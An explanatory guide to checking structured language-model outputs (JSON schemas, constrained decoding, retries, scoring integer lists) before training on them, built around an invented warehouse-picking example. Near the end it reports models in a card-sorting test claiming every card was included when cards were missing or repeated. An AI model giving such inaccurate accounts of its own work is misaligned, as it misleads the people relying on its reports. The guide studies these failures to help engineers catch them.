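# Checking structured labels and plans written by language models before training on them

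## What structured labels and plans are, and how they can be wrong

A language model is a program that continues text. Most people use one to get prose replies to their questions, but other programs use language models too, and they need structured outputs, which are answers in a fixed form such as a record with named fields, a list of steps for a machine, a choice among options or a row of integers. Developers often keep these answers as labels, the reference answers from which another model learns. Before training on a batch of labels, someone has to decide whether the batch is good enough. This is harder than it looks because an answer can have the right form and still be wrong.

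### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer of m tokens is therefore a product, and Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, describe language models in this standard way:

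p(x₁, …, xₘ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

When the model writes the fourth number in a list, the first three are already part of its input, whether they are right or wrong.

Sampling means picking the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the same question can bring different answers on different runs. Temperature, written τ, sets how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula that Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, state as follows:

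pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at zero the software always picks that token. This makes answers more repeatable, but not necessarily better. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.7 and the right digit 0.3. At temperature 0.5 the wrong digit's probability rises to about 0.84, and at zero the wrong digit appears on every run. Freeman and colleagues note more generally that lowering the temperature cannot prevent errors that come from missing or outdated associations in the model's parameters.

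### Schemas

Most structured outputs use JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields, lists and values. A schema formally describes what a particular JSON answer must look like. Google's *Structured outputs* guide lists the schema rules that its Gemini models support: the type of each field (text, integer, true or false, list), which fields must be present, a set of permitted values, minimum and maximum values for numbers, and minimum and maximum lengths for lists.

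OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide describes two ways to request JSON. The older "JSON mode" produces JSON that a program can parse but doesn't guarantee that it fits a particular schema. The newer feature also matches the output to a schema the developer supplies. The usual technique for this is constrained decoding, which at each step blocks tokens that would break the schema. Even then, the output can be malformed if the model refuses the request or reaches a length limit.

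OpenAI and Google promise only that an output will match its schema. OpenAI warns that its structured outputs "can still contain mistakes", and that a model given input unrelated to the schema may invent values to fill the fields. Google tells developers to plan for outputs that are "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect". One of OpenAI's examples solves 8x + 7 = −23 as a list of steps, each with an explanation and a result, followed by a field for the final answer, x = −15/4. The schema requires only that this last field be text, so the wrong answer x = 15/4 would also be valid.

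### How an output becomes a label

In an early example, *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained small game-playing agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. To produce the reward, they gave GPT-3 a description of the game, what the user wanted and what the agent had just done, and asked whether this met the user's wishes. A hand-written parser turned the reply into a 0 or a 1, which served as the agent's reward. In one game, the agent had to accept or reject a proposed split of money, and the trained agents' accuracy tracked that of the labels. When the researchers showed GPT-3 a single example without its usual explanation, label accuracy fell by about 32% on average and agent accuracy by about 29%. An incorrect label parses as easily as a correct one, so the parsing step would not have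 revealed the drop, which the researchers saw only because they had written down the true rewards for comparison.

Labels can also be preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) asked GPT-4 to compare 1,800 pairs of routes that an agent had taken through a maze and choose the better route in each pair. They used the answers to train a reward model, a network that predicts which behaviour the labeller would prefer, and then used the reward model to train the agent. GPT-4 chose the route shown second in 56% of pairs and the one shown first in 43%, a bias caused by the layout of the prompt. A format check would not have detected this bias. To correct for it, they asked about every pair twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the answers.

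One reason to use a language model as a labeller is that agents trained on its preferences can outperform a stronger model that chooses the actions itself. Klissarov and colleagues found this in a word game, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated robot control. In web tasks, the two did equally well.

### The warehouse order

An invented example will serve from here on. A warehouse has five numbered bins and a picking cart run by a small controller, a network too limited to interpret a customer's order by itself. An engineer has a language model label a batch of past orders and plans to train the controller on the labels. One customer wants 12 items: three of the product in bin 1, four from bin 3, two from bin 4 and three from bin 5. A right label looks like this:

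```
{
  "steps": ["go to bin 1", "pick 3", "go to bin 3", "pick 4",
            "go to bin 4", "pick 2", "go to bin 5", "pick 3",
            "go to packing table"],
  "sensors": ["bin_scales", "gripper_pressure"],
  "counts": [3, 0, 4, 2, 3]
}
```

The steps are a plan. The sensors are a feature selection, the subset of the cart's readings that matter for this order. The counts are the number of items to take from each bin. The schema requires a list of steps, a list of sensor names from a fixed set, and exactly five integers between 0 and 12. The engineer adds a small program to check that the counts add up to the size of the order, because neither Google nor OpenAI lists a rule about a list's sum among the rules its schemas support.

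Suppose the model returns [3,4,0,2,3]. The list has five integers, all in range, and they add up to 12, but the cart would take four items from bin 2, which the customer did not order, and none from bin 3. The sum check catches any single wrong count, but it misses errors that cancel out. Of the 1,820 lists of five non-negative integers that add up to 12, only one is right for this order. The schema also accepts errors in the other two fields, such as a plan that sends the cart to the packing table before it has picked anything, or a selection that leaves out the bin scales.

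### Four separate questions

Whether an output is usable depends on four questions: whether a program can parse it, whether it satisfies the schema, whether it is correct, and whether the model gives it again when asked the same question. An output must parse to satisfy the schema, but otherwise a yes to one question doesn't answer any of the others. The table shows four possible answers to the same order, with invented figures for how often each appeared in 20 runs.

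| Answer | Parses | Fits the schema | Right counts | Recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[3,0,4,2,3` | no, the closing bracket is missing | no | yes, to a human reader | 20 of 20 |
| `[3,0,4,2,"3"]` | yes | no, the last entry is text | yes | 20 of 20 |
| `[3,4,0,2,3]` | yes | yes | no | 20 of 20 |
| `[3,0,4,2,3]` | yes | yes | yes | 11 of 20 |

The malformed answers stop the program, so someone fixes the problem. Asking the question twice reveals that the right answer is unstable. But no test that the engineer can run without knowing the right counts will show that [3,4,0,2,3] is wrong, and the engineer may even trust it more because the model returns it every time. Freeman and colleagues, who built a method that repeats a question until successive answers agree, state that stability does not guarantee correctness. They also report a related failure from a working industrial system. Given prompts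 with many requirements, the model dropped some of them without warning and returned documents that had the complete structure but lacked some of the required content.

A silent error is a wrong output that passes every automatic check applied to it without a warning. Whether an error is silent therefore depends on the checks. For example, [3,0,4,2,4] is a silent error if the engineer validates only the schema, but not if the engineer also runs the sum check.

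Silent errors are common. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each returned value with a reference answer. On text sources, 99.9% of the records from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema. On average, 82.5% of the values in a record were right, and 48.6% of the records were entirely right. In one meeting transcript, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35", which is plausible and satisfies the schema.

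These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The scoring requires an exact match, so "United States" counts as an error where the reference has "American", and the models ran with reasoning turned off where the provider allowed it. But the gap between valid form and correct values was roughly 15 to 25 percentage points across the models, which is probably too wide for differences in wording to explain. The benchmark's makers also have their own model in the ranking.

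### From single elements to whole lists

The share of correct records (48.6%) is lower than the share of correct values (82.5%) because one wrong value makes the whole record wrong. If each of n elements in a list is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole list is right with probability p^n. For ten elements at 98% each, that is 0.98^10, or about 0.82, so nearly one list in five contains an error. At 90% per element, the example that Freeman and colleagues use, the probability that all ten are right is about 0.35.

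*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple upper bound. If the error rate is ε = 1 − p, the chance that all n elements are correct is at most e^(−εn), here e^(−0.2), or again about 0.82. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the length at which the chance of a perfect result drops to s as ln(s)/ln(p). A list has an even chance of being perfect at about 34 elements if p is 98% and about 69 if p is 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the usable length.

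All of this assumes that errors are independent, but language models' errors are not. Errors in different elements can have the same cause. For example, a model that misreads how the bins are numbered will get several counts wrong. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, a mistake near the start of a plan can also carry through the rest. Errors are also more common in harder orders.

Clustered errors can raise or lower the share of fully correct lists relative to p^n, depending on how p is measured. Suppose p is the average over a finished batch of 1,000 ten-element lists, and 2% of the elements are wrong. If the 200 wrong elements all fall in different lists, 80% of the lists are fully correct; if they fill 20 lists completely, 98% are. Assuming independent errors gives 82%, near the bottom of that range, and clustering raises the share. For example, if the model makes no errors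 on nine lists in ten and gets each element of the tenth right 80% of the time, the average is still 98%, but about 91% of the lists are fully correct. Freeman and colleagues write that clustered errors can push the share below p^n, because one wrong assumption sets off a cascade. That can happen if p comes from testing elements one at a time, where no cascade can occur, but it doesn't follow if p is the batch average, which already counts the cascade's errors.

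Suppose the model always makes the warehouse counts add up to 12, so that even wrong lists pass the sum check. Any wrong list then has at least two wrong counts. If 98% of counts are right, a list of five has 0.1 wrong counts on average, so at most 5% of lists can be wrong, compared with 9.6% if errors were independent.

The opposite happens when p is measured at the beginning of a task and accuracy then declines. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, looking up one number per turn in a table they could see. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. If accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, a model would have an 86% chance of making no mistakes in 15 turns, but the best model in that test had fallen below 50% by then. The researchers then edited the conversation history to separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. Accuracy at turn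 100 was still below its starting level when every earlier answer was corrected, so length alone reduces accuracy. Inserting errors into the history lowered accuracy further, although models that reason before answering largely avoided this.

Only the harm from length lowers the share of perfect lists, because further mistakes in a list that already contains an error lower only the average.

Failure rates do not always rise, however. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents on research-engineering tasks fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, which is the continuous form of p^n. Ord abandoned the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. For every model, the estimated failure rate fell as tasks went on, so agents succeeded more often on very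 long tasks, and less often on short ones, than a constant rate implies. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because agents would fail the hard ones early, leaving mostly easy ones.

The closest evidence for plain lists of digits comes from *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026), which used about 200,000 prompts to test eight mechanical tasks, such as reversing a list. The independent formula did not fit the data well. The paper instead proposes that small internal errors build up with length and produce a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Accuracy would then stay close to 100% for short lists and drop for longer ones. This pattern matched most of the tasks but failed outright on one. If it also holds for the counts in a warehouse order, a p measured on five bins will be too optimistic for a warehouse with fifty.

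## Getting output that a program can read

A program has to read the warehouse labels before anyone can check whether they are right. The engineer's program sends a prompt, collects the generated text, extracts the JSON, parses it, validates it against the schema and runs checks across fields. Records that fail are retried, repaired or rejected. Every stage can lose or change records, so even routine implementation decisions affect what the controller learns.

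### From prompt to checked record

The prompt should describe the structure even if the software also enforces it. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) gave 995 synthetic office emails to 22 open-weight models and to GPT-4o, and asked for JSON records. With JSON mode on but no description of the structure, the models produced a total of 2,271 entirely correct records. Adding the schema and an example to the prompt raised the total to 6,800.

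The next step is to extract the JSON, because models often wrap it in a code fence (lines of three backticks that mark a block of code) or add a sentence such as "Here is the plan". Stripping these is usually harmless, but extraction can go wrong when a reply contains two JSON objects, such as a draft and a correction. A script that keeps the first will save the draft, and nothing later in the pipeline will reveal the mistake.

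Parsing then turns the text into data, and truncation is a common cause of failure. Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* lists unterminated strings, repeated newlines and incomplete structures as typical signs. Models that reason before they answer can reach the token limit before they start writing the JSON. A developer's forum post, *GPT-5 mini returns incomplete response*, describes this happening with a limit of 8,000 tokens, most of which the model used for reasoning and web searches.

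The parse failure rate on one task does not reliably predict the rate on another. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to school maths problems failed to parse, compared with 3.5% on a word puzzle and none on a sports question. The model is old, but such large differences between tasks are a reason to measure failures on the actual prompts.

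The table shows where the usual failures surface in the warehouse pipeline.

| Failure | Example | First stage that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence or added prose | "Here is the plan:" before the JSON | parsing, unless extraction removes it |
| Truncation | the text stops after "pick 4" | parsing |
| Missing field | no `sensors` | schema validation |
| Wrong type | `"3"` instead of `3` | schema validation |
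| Invented sensor | `"bin_camera"` | schema validation, because the schema lists the sensors |
| Invented bin | "go to bin 6" | a custom check, because steps are free text |
| Wrong total | counts that add up to 13 | the sum check |

Besides adding up the counts, a program can compare them with the steps, since both describe the same picks. It totals the picks from each bin in the steps and checks that the totals match the counts. If the steps take four items from bin 3 but the counts are [3,4,0,2,3], the record fails. This check won't catch the error if the model misread the order before writing either field, because both fields will contain the same mistake.

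### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents many of these failures during generation. It works as follows:

1. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted string. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes in *OpenAI structured outputs*, gave this conversion as the reason that the first request with a new schema is slow.
2. At each step, a parser takes the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes.
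3. The software masks all other tokens, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises, dividing each remaining probability by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
5. It samples a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 2.

If V is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the new probability is q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(v), where the sum runs over the tokens v in V.

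Suppose a customer's note giving the count for bin 4 is illegible. The model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.90, "7" a probability of 0.06 and "3" a probability of 0.04. The schema allows only digits, so the software masks "unknown" and rescales the remaining probabilities, which add up to 0.10. "7" now has 0.06/0.10 = 0.60 and "3" has 0.40. At temperature zero, the software picks "7" every time. The dataset now contains a label even though the model's most likely response was to abstain, and a log of the final probability would show 60%, which looks fairly confident. Where the software exposes the total probability of the allowed tokens before masking, here 0.10, that total is worth saving because a low value is a warning sign.

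Rejection sampling, which means generating freely and retrying until a digit appears, doesn't help. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it follows the model's own distribution among valid outputs. In this example, it would take ten attempts on average and still return "7" 60% of the time.

Over several tokens, masking can also change the odds between valid answers. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this, and *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a small example from it. A model writes five binary digits and gives all 32 strings the same probability. The grammar permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. But both 0 and 1 can start a valid string, so masking leaves the first digit at 50/50. After a 0, masking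 forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears half the time. In general, this happens because masking allows any token that can still lead to a valid ending, however improbable that ending is (*GrammarRL*, 2026).

Calculating the correct probabilities exactly is impractical, so researchers approximate them. Park and colleagues used earlier samples to estimate which beginnings lead to valid endings. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model for each grammar to adjust the token probabilities. This brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than plain masking did, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much distributions differ), and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. Both methods approximate what the model would have written under the constraint, and that output may still be wrong.

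### Letting the model answer "unknown"

The obvious remedy for the illegible note is to allow "unknown", or JSON's empty value `null`, for every count. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested this remedy on questions that had no answer, asking thirteen models to describe the public reaction to social media posts that had engagement figures but no replies. In free text, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When a JSON schema required a sentiment and a list of themes, it invented them in all 40 trials, but it never did so when the schema also allowed "insufficient evidence".

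The option helped other models much less. The nine open-weight models still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Usman then ran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, so that the option was always available. Across 200 trials, none of them used it for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. The format is probably not the main cause, because the open-weight models had already invented a reaction in 65% to 100% of trials in free text. An "unknown" option can only help a model that already tends to abstain, so the engineer should test it on orders with a detail deliberately removed.

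The type of field also affects whether a model invents an answer. On support tickets with no transcript of the call, GPT-5.5 always picked a customer sentiment when the field was required, but it never invented a quotation and instead wrote "no quote available" in the text field. A field with a fixed list of options doesn't allow such a note.

Some models abstained by breaking the format. When the schema required a reaction, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in prose all 40 times instead of inventing one. A pipeline that counts only valid JSON would score GPT-5.5 at 100% on those posts and Haiku at 0%.

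### Whether a required format makes the content worse

Tam and colleagues started a dispute over whether asking for JSON makes answers worse. They tested five small or inexpensive models from 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter, while on classification tasks JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

Some of the damage had specific causes. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to help. Claude 3 Haiku's maths score fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, and its 60% parse failure rate on those problems may account for much of that. But parse failures can't explain every drop, because Llama 3 8B lost 38 percentage points on the last-letter task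 with almost none.

The engineer Will Kurt replied later in 2024 that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the losses. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) reran three of the reasoning tasks using Kurt's prompts and Llama 3.1 8B. Constrained decoding did not reduce accuracy on any of them. On maths problems, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the software.

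These results are compatible if most of the harm comes from the request for a format and little from constrained decoding. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested this directly by comparing free text, a prompt that asks for a format, and the same prompt with constrained decoding. Across six open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, the request alone reduced accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding reduced it by a further 1.6. In a wider set of the paper's runs, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, but accuracy stayed about the same.

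Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. The one exception came under constrained decoding, where GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths when the software enforced XML, an older markup format, because it filled the answer field with placeholder text. It had no such problem with enforced JSON.

For open-weight models, Lee and colleagues recommend letting the model answer in free text, then converting the answer with a second call. Two calls did significantly better than one in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The conversion can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues saw with Llama 3 8B, so the engineer should keep both the original answer and the converted one. A precaution that needs no second call is to put a reasoning field first in the schema. The tests focused on reasoning,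 and Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on simple extraction.

### How much of a schema the software enforces

Constrained decoding guarantees a valid record only if the software supports every rule in the schema. Geng and colleagues measured this support with 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub and Kubernetes. They tested OpenAI's and Google's services and four open-source engines, the programs that compute the masks. The open-source engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, and each schema got one attempt.

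They counted the schemas that an engine accepted without an error, then those for which it produced a valid output. The compliance rate is the second number divided by the first. These are some of the results for the hard GitHub schemas, which have 100 to 500 fields:

| Method | Schemas accepted | Valid output, share of all schemas | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 13% | 13% |
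| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's service had a perfect compliance rate because it rejected 91% of the schemas at the outset. Its row isn't directly comparable with the others because it ran a different model. Guidance's ranking also calls for some caution, since the benchmark's code sits in the Guidance project's own repository.

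A separate test covered 45 categories of schema rules. XGrammar let invalid records through in 38 of them, and Guidance in one. Engines also blocked valid records, which is worse for labelling because the right answer may be one of them.

*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models from 2024 and early 2025 follow a format from the prompt alone. In its 2,035 examples, models either write an output from a description or convert one format into another. The examples cover 18 formats, including JSON, web pages and diagrams. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 75.58 out of 100, and the best open-weight models scored about ten points lower. All models scored above 95% on easy tasks such as writing Markdown, and below 50% on some diagram formats.

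These scores give partial credit, so they are not compliance rates. For text formats, 20% of the score depends on whether the output parses and 80% on the share of required elements it contains. A warehouse record missing one of its three fields would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.73, though the controller could not use it. In the published JSON example, the rules only test whether certain fields exist, so an output with the wrong contents could still earn full marks.

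The providers have since made schema enforcement a standard feature. OpenAI launched it in August 2024 with *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* and reported a 100% schema match in its own tests, compared with less than 40% for an older model without the feature. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a similar feature, which became generally available in February 2026.

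Providers currently guarantee only the schema rules they support. OpenAI supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. Anthropic's developer guide promises valid JSON with the right types and required fields, again with limits on the schema. According to AWS's *Structured output* guide, Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't support minimum or maximum values for numbers, and it supports minimum list lengths of only 0 and 1. Bedrock therefore can't enforce the warehouse rule of five integers between 0 and 12, although Google's service supports rules of this kind. It is safest to run a full schema validator on every record, whatever the provider enforces.

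AWS warns that a token limit can still cut the JSON short, as it can with OpenAI's service. Sanders described a rarer case in which the model gets stuck repeating valid text and never closes the object.

### Retries, repairs and default values

When a program can't read a record, the engineer can ask the model again, fix the text or discard the record. At temperature zero, an identical request will usually fail in the same way, so a retry needs a different prompt or a higher temperature. Many pipelines change the prompt by adding the error message. Raising the temperature introduces other format failures.

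In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) used such a loop, with up to three attempts, to turn questions about software into JSON queries. Two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters always ended with a query that ran, but only 55% and 58% of their results were right. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended with a query that ran in 65% and 53% of trials.

Retrying against a check can turn visible failures into silent errors. Suppose each attempt at a difficult order has a 50% chance of being right, a 40% chance of failing the sum check and a 10% chance of being wrong but adding up to 12. With one attempt, 10 orders in 100 get a wrong label that passes the check and 40 get no label. If the program retries until the sum is right, and attempts are independent, every order gets a label but about 17 in 100 are silently wrong. The error message can make this worse, because a model given the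 message "the counts must add up to 12" can pass the check by lowering any count, including a correct one.

Repairs are safest when they change only the notation, such as removing a code fence or turning `"3"` into `3`. Tam and colleagues improved scores by having a second model reformat broken answers. Closing the brackets of a truncated record is riskier. If the cart's step list is cut off after "pick 4", adding the missing bracket produces a shorter plan that parses and may fit the schema but omits the last two bins.

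Dropping the failures biases the dataset if hard items fail more often. Suppose a batch has 800 short orders, of which 2% fail, and 200 long orders, of which 30% fail. The pipeline drops 16 short orders and 60 long ones, so the share of long orders falls from 20% to about 15%. The controller then trains on fewer of the orders it most needs to learn.

Leaving out failed trials also makes the labeller look better than it is. In Narasimhan's test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right in 21 of 60 trials (35%), and the 70-billion-parameter one in 33 of 60 (55%). But the small model produced a working query in only 32 trials. If only those trials are counted, its accuracy rises to 66%, higher than the large model's 55%.

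Default values keep the item but invent its label. The *Structured outputs* guide from SubQ, another model provider, advises developers to define fallbacks for missing data, such as 0 for a sum of money that doesn't apply. That may suit an application, but in training data a zero that means "not stated" looks the same as a zero that means "none". Likewise, if the warehouse program selects every sensor whenever it can't read the selection, the 76 failures above become 76 labels in which every sensor matters. Because 60 of them belong to long orders, a model can learn to treat every sensor as relevant when an order is long. It is better to record the failure and leave the item out of training until someone has labelled it.

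### What to log and how to count

For each item, the engineer should save the raw text of every attempt, the prompt, the schema, the model version and the sampling settings. The engineer should also record why generation stopped, any refusal, the stage at which each attempt failed, and every repair made or default value filled in. The engineer can later use these records to check whether failures cluster in long orders, or whether a repair rule has been damaging plans.

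Singh and colleagues count an output as passing only if it parses to a JSON object or list and validates against the schema. This defines the numerator of the pass rate. To illustrate the denominator, suppose 1,000 orders go in and 880 records pass at the first attempt. The program retries the other 120 once, and 70 more pass. Of the 50 that still fail, 20 are refusals.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
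| First attempts that pass, out of all orders | 880 / 1,000 = 88.0% |
| Orders with a passing record after the retry, out of all orders | 950 / 1,000 = 95.0% |
| Passing records out of all calls to the model | 950 / 1,120 = 84.8% |
| Passing records, leaving out refusals | 950 / 980 = 96.9% |

The denominator should be every order submitted, including those that were refused, timed out or had a schema that the engine rejected. Any report should give the first two rates together, because the first measures the model and prompt, and the second measures the whole pipeline. Default values should count as failures, since otherwise the rate would be 100% however badly the model did. The engineer should also calculate both rates separately for short and long orders, because an overall rate of 95% can hide a much lower rate among the long ones.

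## Scoring the values in a valid record

To measure how often valid records contain wrong values, the engineer needs gold labels, which are reference answers to compare with the model's outputs. For example, a careful person could read 200 past warehouse orders and write the correct record for each. There are several ways to score a record against its gold label, and each misses some kinds of error.

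### Five scores for a record

Singh and colleagues start by breaking both records into single values, each with a path that gives its location. The right warehouse record has 16 values: nine steps, two sensors and five counts. Let G be the set of paths in the gold record, P the set in the model's record and O the paths that appear in both. Their main scores are:

- Exact match is 1 if the two records are identical, ignoring the order of the named fields, and 0 otherwise.
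- Value accuracy = (number of paths in G where the two values are identical) / |G|.
- Token overlap gives each value partial credit of 2 × (words in common) / (words in the gold value + words in the model's value), then averages over G.
- Path recall = |O| / |G|.
- Structure coverage = 2|O| / (|P| + |G|), which falls if the model leaves values out or adds extra ones.

The table applies them to three faulty warehouse records, each with a single fault.

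| Fault | Exact match | Value accuracy | Token overlap | Path recall | Structure coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts for bins 2 and 3 swapped | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both steps for bin 3 missing | 0 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Unneeded third sensor added | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Value accuracy gives the record with the extra sensor full marks because it covers only paths in the gold record. It penalizes the plan with two missing steps heavily because the later steps all move up two places, so seven of the nine steps no longer match.

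Token overlap is a poor score for labels that depend on numbers. "Pick 4" scores 0.5 when the right step is "pick 3". In the meeting transcript from the first section, "25 to 35" scores 0.57 against the gold value "15 to 35 years", although the lower age is wrong. Token overlap also gives "United States" no credit against "American". *Fin_Agent at FinEval 2026* (2026), which describes a system for financial text, reports a similar problem. The system's developers found an answer with an altered monetary scale, an error their validator did not test for, and they note that their word-overlap score doesn't measure factual accuracy.

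### Records that fail the schema

Gating means giving a record zero for its contents if it fails the schema, even if some of its values are right. This makes sense for the warehouse, because the controller can't use an invalid record.

Singh and colleagues use a second gate, based on structure coverage. On text sources, the gate sets value accuracy and token overlap to zero if coverage is below 0.95. The plan with two missing steps has a coverage of 0.93, so its value accuracy would fall from 0.56 to 0. On the other sources, the gate multiplies the scores by (coverage / 0.90)², capped at 1, so the same plan would lose nothing. A published value accuracy can therefore depend heavily on the gate.

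*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on filling in schemas from 35 PDF documents, and only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid JSON. Within the valid outputs, 72.9% of fields were right. Gating, which counts every field of an invalid output as wrong, lowered the figure to 4.6%.

Neither number is a good summary. One schema for financial filings had 369 fields and accounts for 84% of the field evaluations, but no model produced a valid record for it. Without that schema, the gated score rises to 28.0%. The ungated score is inflated because it covers mostly easy documents. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on valid outputs (80.4%), but it produced only 13 of them, and 10 of those came from the easiest type of document.

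### Scoring a row of integers

For a gold list g and a model's list x, each with n integers, three simple scores are:

- whole-vector match: 1 if xᵢ = gᵢ at every position, and 0 otherwise
- per-position accuracy: (number of positions where xᵢ = gᵢ) / n
- sum of absolute errors: Σ |xᵢ − gᵢ|

The correct counts for the warehouse order are [3,0,4,2,3]. The table lists scores for five wrong answers, each with a whole-vector match of 0. The "order ignored" column shows how many of the five numbers match regardless of position.

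| Answer | Fault | Positions right | Sum of absolute errors | Order ignored | Sum check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[3,4,0,2,3]` | two counts swapped | 3 of 5 | 8 | 5 of 5 | passes |
| `[3,1,3,2,3]` | one item taken from the wrong bin | 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 of 5 | passes |
| `[0,3,0,4,2]` | list shifted by one place | 0 of 5 | 13 | 4 of 5 | fails |
| `[3,3,0,4,2]` | list shifted, last count moved to the front | 1 of 5 | 10 | 5 of 5 | passes |
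| `[6,0,8,4,6]` | every count doubled | 1 of 5 | 12 | 2 of 5 | fails |

The first two answers have the same per-position accuracy but different sums of absolute errors. A large gap between the "order ignored" score and per-position accuracy suggests the model has the right numbers in the wrong places. To confirm a shift, the engineer can move the list back one place and score it again. After this move, the four numbers in [0,3,0,4,2] that still overlap with the gold list all match. To detect a scale error, the engineer can divide each count by its gold value, skipping gold values of zero. In the last row, the ratio is always 2.

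The sum of absolute errors only makes sense for quantities. If the integers were product codes, 7 would be no closer to 8 than to 80.

Per-position accuracy is also misleading when most of the correct values are zero. In a warehouse with fifty bins, an order that uses four of them has 46 zeros, so a list of fifty zeros scores 92%. It is better to score only the bins where the gold list or the model's list has a non-zero count, which gives the list of zeros a score of 0%.

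Some integers are ratings on an ordered scale, such as 1 for low urgency, 2 for normal and 3 for urgent. A common score for these is weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings on the scale. The chance figure is the disagreement that would result if the model gave each rating as often as it does now but assigned the ratings to orders at random.

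Suppose the gold labels for 100 orders are 50 low, 30 normal and 20 urgent. One model rates ten of the urgent orders as normal, and another rates ten of them as low. Both models are 90% accurate, but the first has a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.91 and the second 0.64. Kappa is calculated from a batch of ratings, so it can't score a single record.

### Errors of length, order and scale

Several studies have found errors of these three kinds, though few of them tested rows of integers written as labels.

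Models often leave records out of long lists. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. (This benchmark is from the company LlamaIndex and is unrelated to the one above.) Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those over fifty. Across the systems, scores fell mainly because whole records were missing. On tables with more than a thousand rows, every model that answered in a single call scored below 10%.

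A program should count the items in a list, because a model's own statement that the list is complete isn't good evidence. In *Card Sorting Simulator* (2025), models sorted cards into groups and sometimes omitted or repeated cards. Their output often ended with a statement that every card was included with no duplicates, even when this was false.

A model's accuracy at one list length may not carry over to the next. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model counted the words in short lists, and its accuracy fell to between 0% and 25% at some odd lengths. A simple classifier recovered the right count from the model's internal state at least 75% of the time at every length, so the right count was probably present in that state but did not reach the answer.

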